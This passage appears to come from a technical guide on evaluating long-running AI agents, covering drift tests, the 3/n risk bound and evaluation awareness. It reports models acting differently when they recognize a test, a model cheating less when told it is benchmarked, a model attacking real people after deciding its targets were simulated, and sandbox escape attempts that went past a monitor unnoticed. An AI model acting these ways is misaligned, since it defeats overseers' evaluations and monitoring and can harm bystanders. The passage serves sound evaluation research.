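With saved states, the evaluator can also easily compare clean and drifted starts, the test described earlier for telling a plateau from slow drift. Suppose the evaluator starts 100 runs on task and 100 off task, and checks them all at step 10,000. For the example agent, about 61% of the first group and 94% of the second will be off task. In a two-state chain, the difference of 0.33 equals λ^10,000.

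With 100 runs in each group, the 95% interval for the difference is 0.23 to 0.44. The influence of the start therefore halves every 4,700 to 8,400 steps (the true figure is 6,300). This test takes 2 million steps, and each run lasts three days. If the label covers several conditions, the difference won't shrink by a constant factor, so the evaluator should check the runs at several points.

Another version uses runs from many different starts. The evaluator calculates each run's average and compares the variation among these averages with the variation expected from the effective sample size. If the averages vary far more than expected, the runs are probably still in separate regions.

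Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement, because runs whose starts all lead to the same region will agree even if the agent has another region that it would never leave. The evaluator should choose starts that differ in ways likely to matter, such as a nearly full context, a summary that has lost a rule, a directory full of failed attempts, or notes from a run that went wrong. An artificial history can help find such regions, but the evaluator still needs the entry rate from ordinary runs to estimate how often a real deployment would reach them.

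### Errors that more runs cannot remove

More runs reduce random error but don't correct for differences between the test and the deployment. An agent can create such a difference if it recognizes that it is being tested. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese summary of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

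A model can consider that it may be in a test and still behave as usual. Anthropic's own audit examined the model's internal activity for signs that this awareness affected behavior. In 43% of transcripts, that activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic says little about the direction or size of the effect.

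The possible damage to the 3/n rule is easy to calculate. Suppose that the agent behaves as it would in deployment in a fraction u of test runs, and never misbehaves in the others because it recognizes the test. The upper limit after n clean runs is then

3/(u × n).

If the agent recognizes the test in 43% of runs, 300 clean runs put an upper bound of about 1.75% on the risk, instead of 1%. At 96%, the bound is 25%. If the agent recognizes every test, no number of runs is enough. These are worst cases because they assume that recognition always suppresses the bad behavior.

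Some evidence suggests that recognition can matter this much. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed models in an environment that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative, and they come from a single environment. But if recognition reduced leaks by the same factor as it reduced Fable 5.2's cheating, 300 clean runs in which the agent recognized the test would support a limit of about 5%.

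This problem may be worse in long tests than in short ones because long tests contain more clues. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance per step of noticing that it is in a test, and remembers once it has noticed. Only 0.5% of 50-step tests are affected by the end. In a 100,000-step test, the agent knows it is being tested for 90% of the steps on average. The steps before it notices come mostly from the start of the run, where the evaluator has the least to learn.

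A model can also behave worse when it thinks it is being tested. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Evaluators should therefore give full weight to a leak in a test, though they may need to give less to a clean run.

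An evaluator can measure the bias by running the same tasks with and without signs of a test, if the behavior is common enough. About 40 runs per condition will detect a drop from 34% to 7% nine times out of ten. Detecting a drop from 1% to 0.2% as reliably takes about 2,000 full-length runs per condition, or 400 million steps in all. In practice, the evaluator has to measure the effect on a more common behavior, such as taking shortcuts, and assume that leaks respond similarly.

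More realistic tests address the cause of the problem. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a tool that simulates realistic deployment environments for this purpose. Contexts saved from real deployments can also help, as long as the tools in the test respond the way the real ones did.

The operator can also apply the 3/n rule to months of actual use, but the result depends on how reliably the monitor detects leaks. 凤凰网科技 reports that 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts in AISI's weakest simulated sandbox succeeded without raising an alarm. The monitor there had access only to the model's actions, and the developer's safeguards were off. If a monitor misses half of all leaks, the operator can conclude from 300 months without an alarm only that the risk is below 2%.
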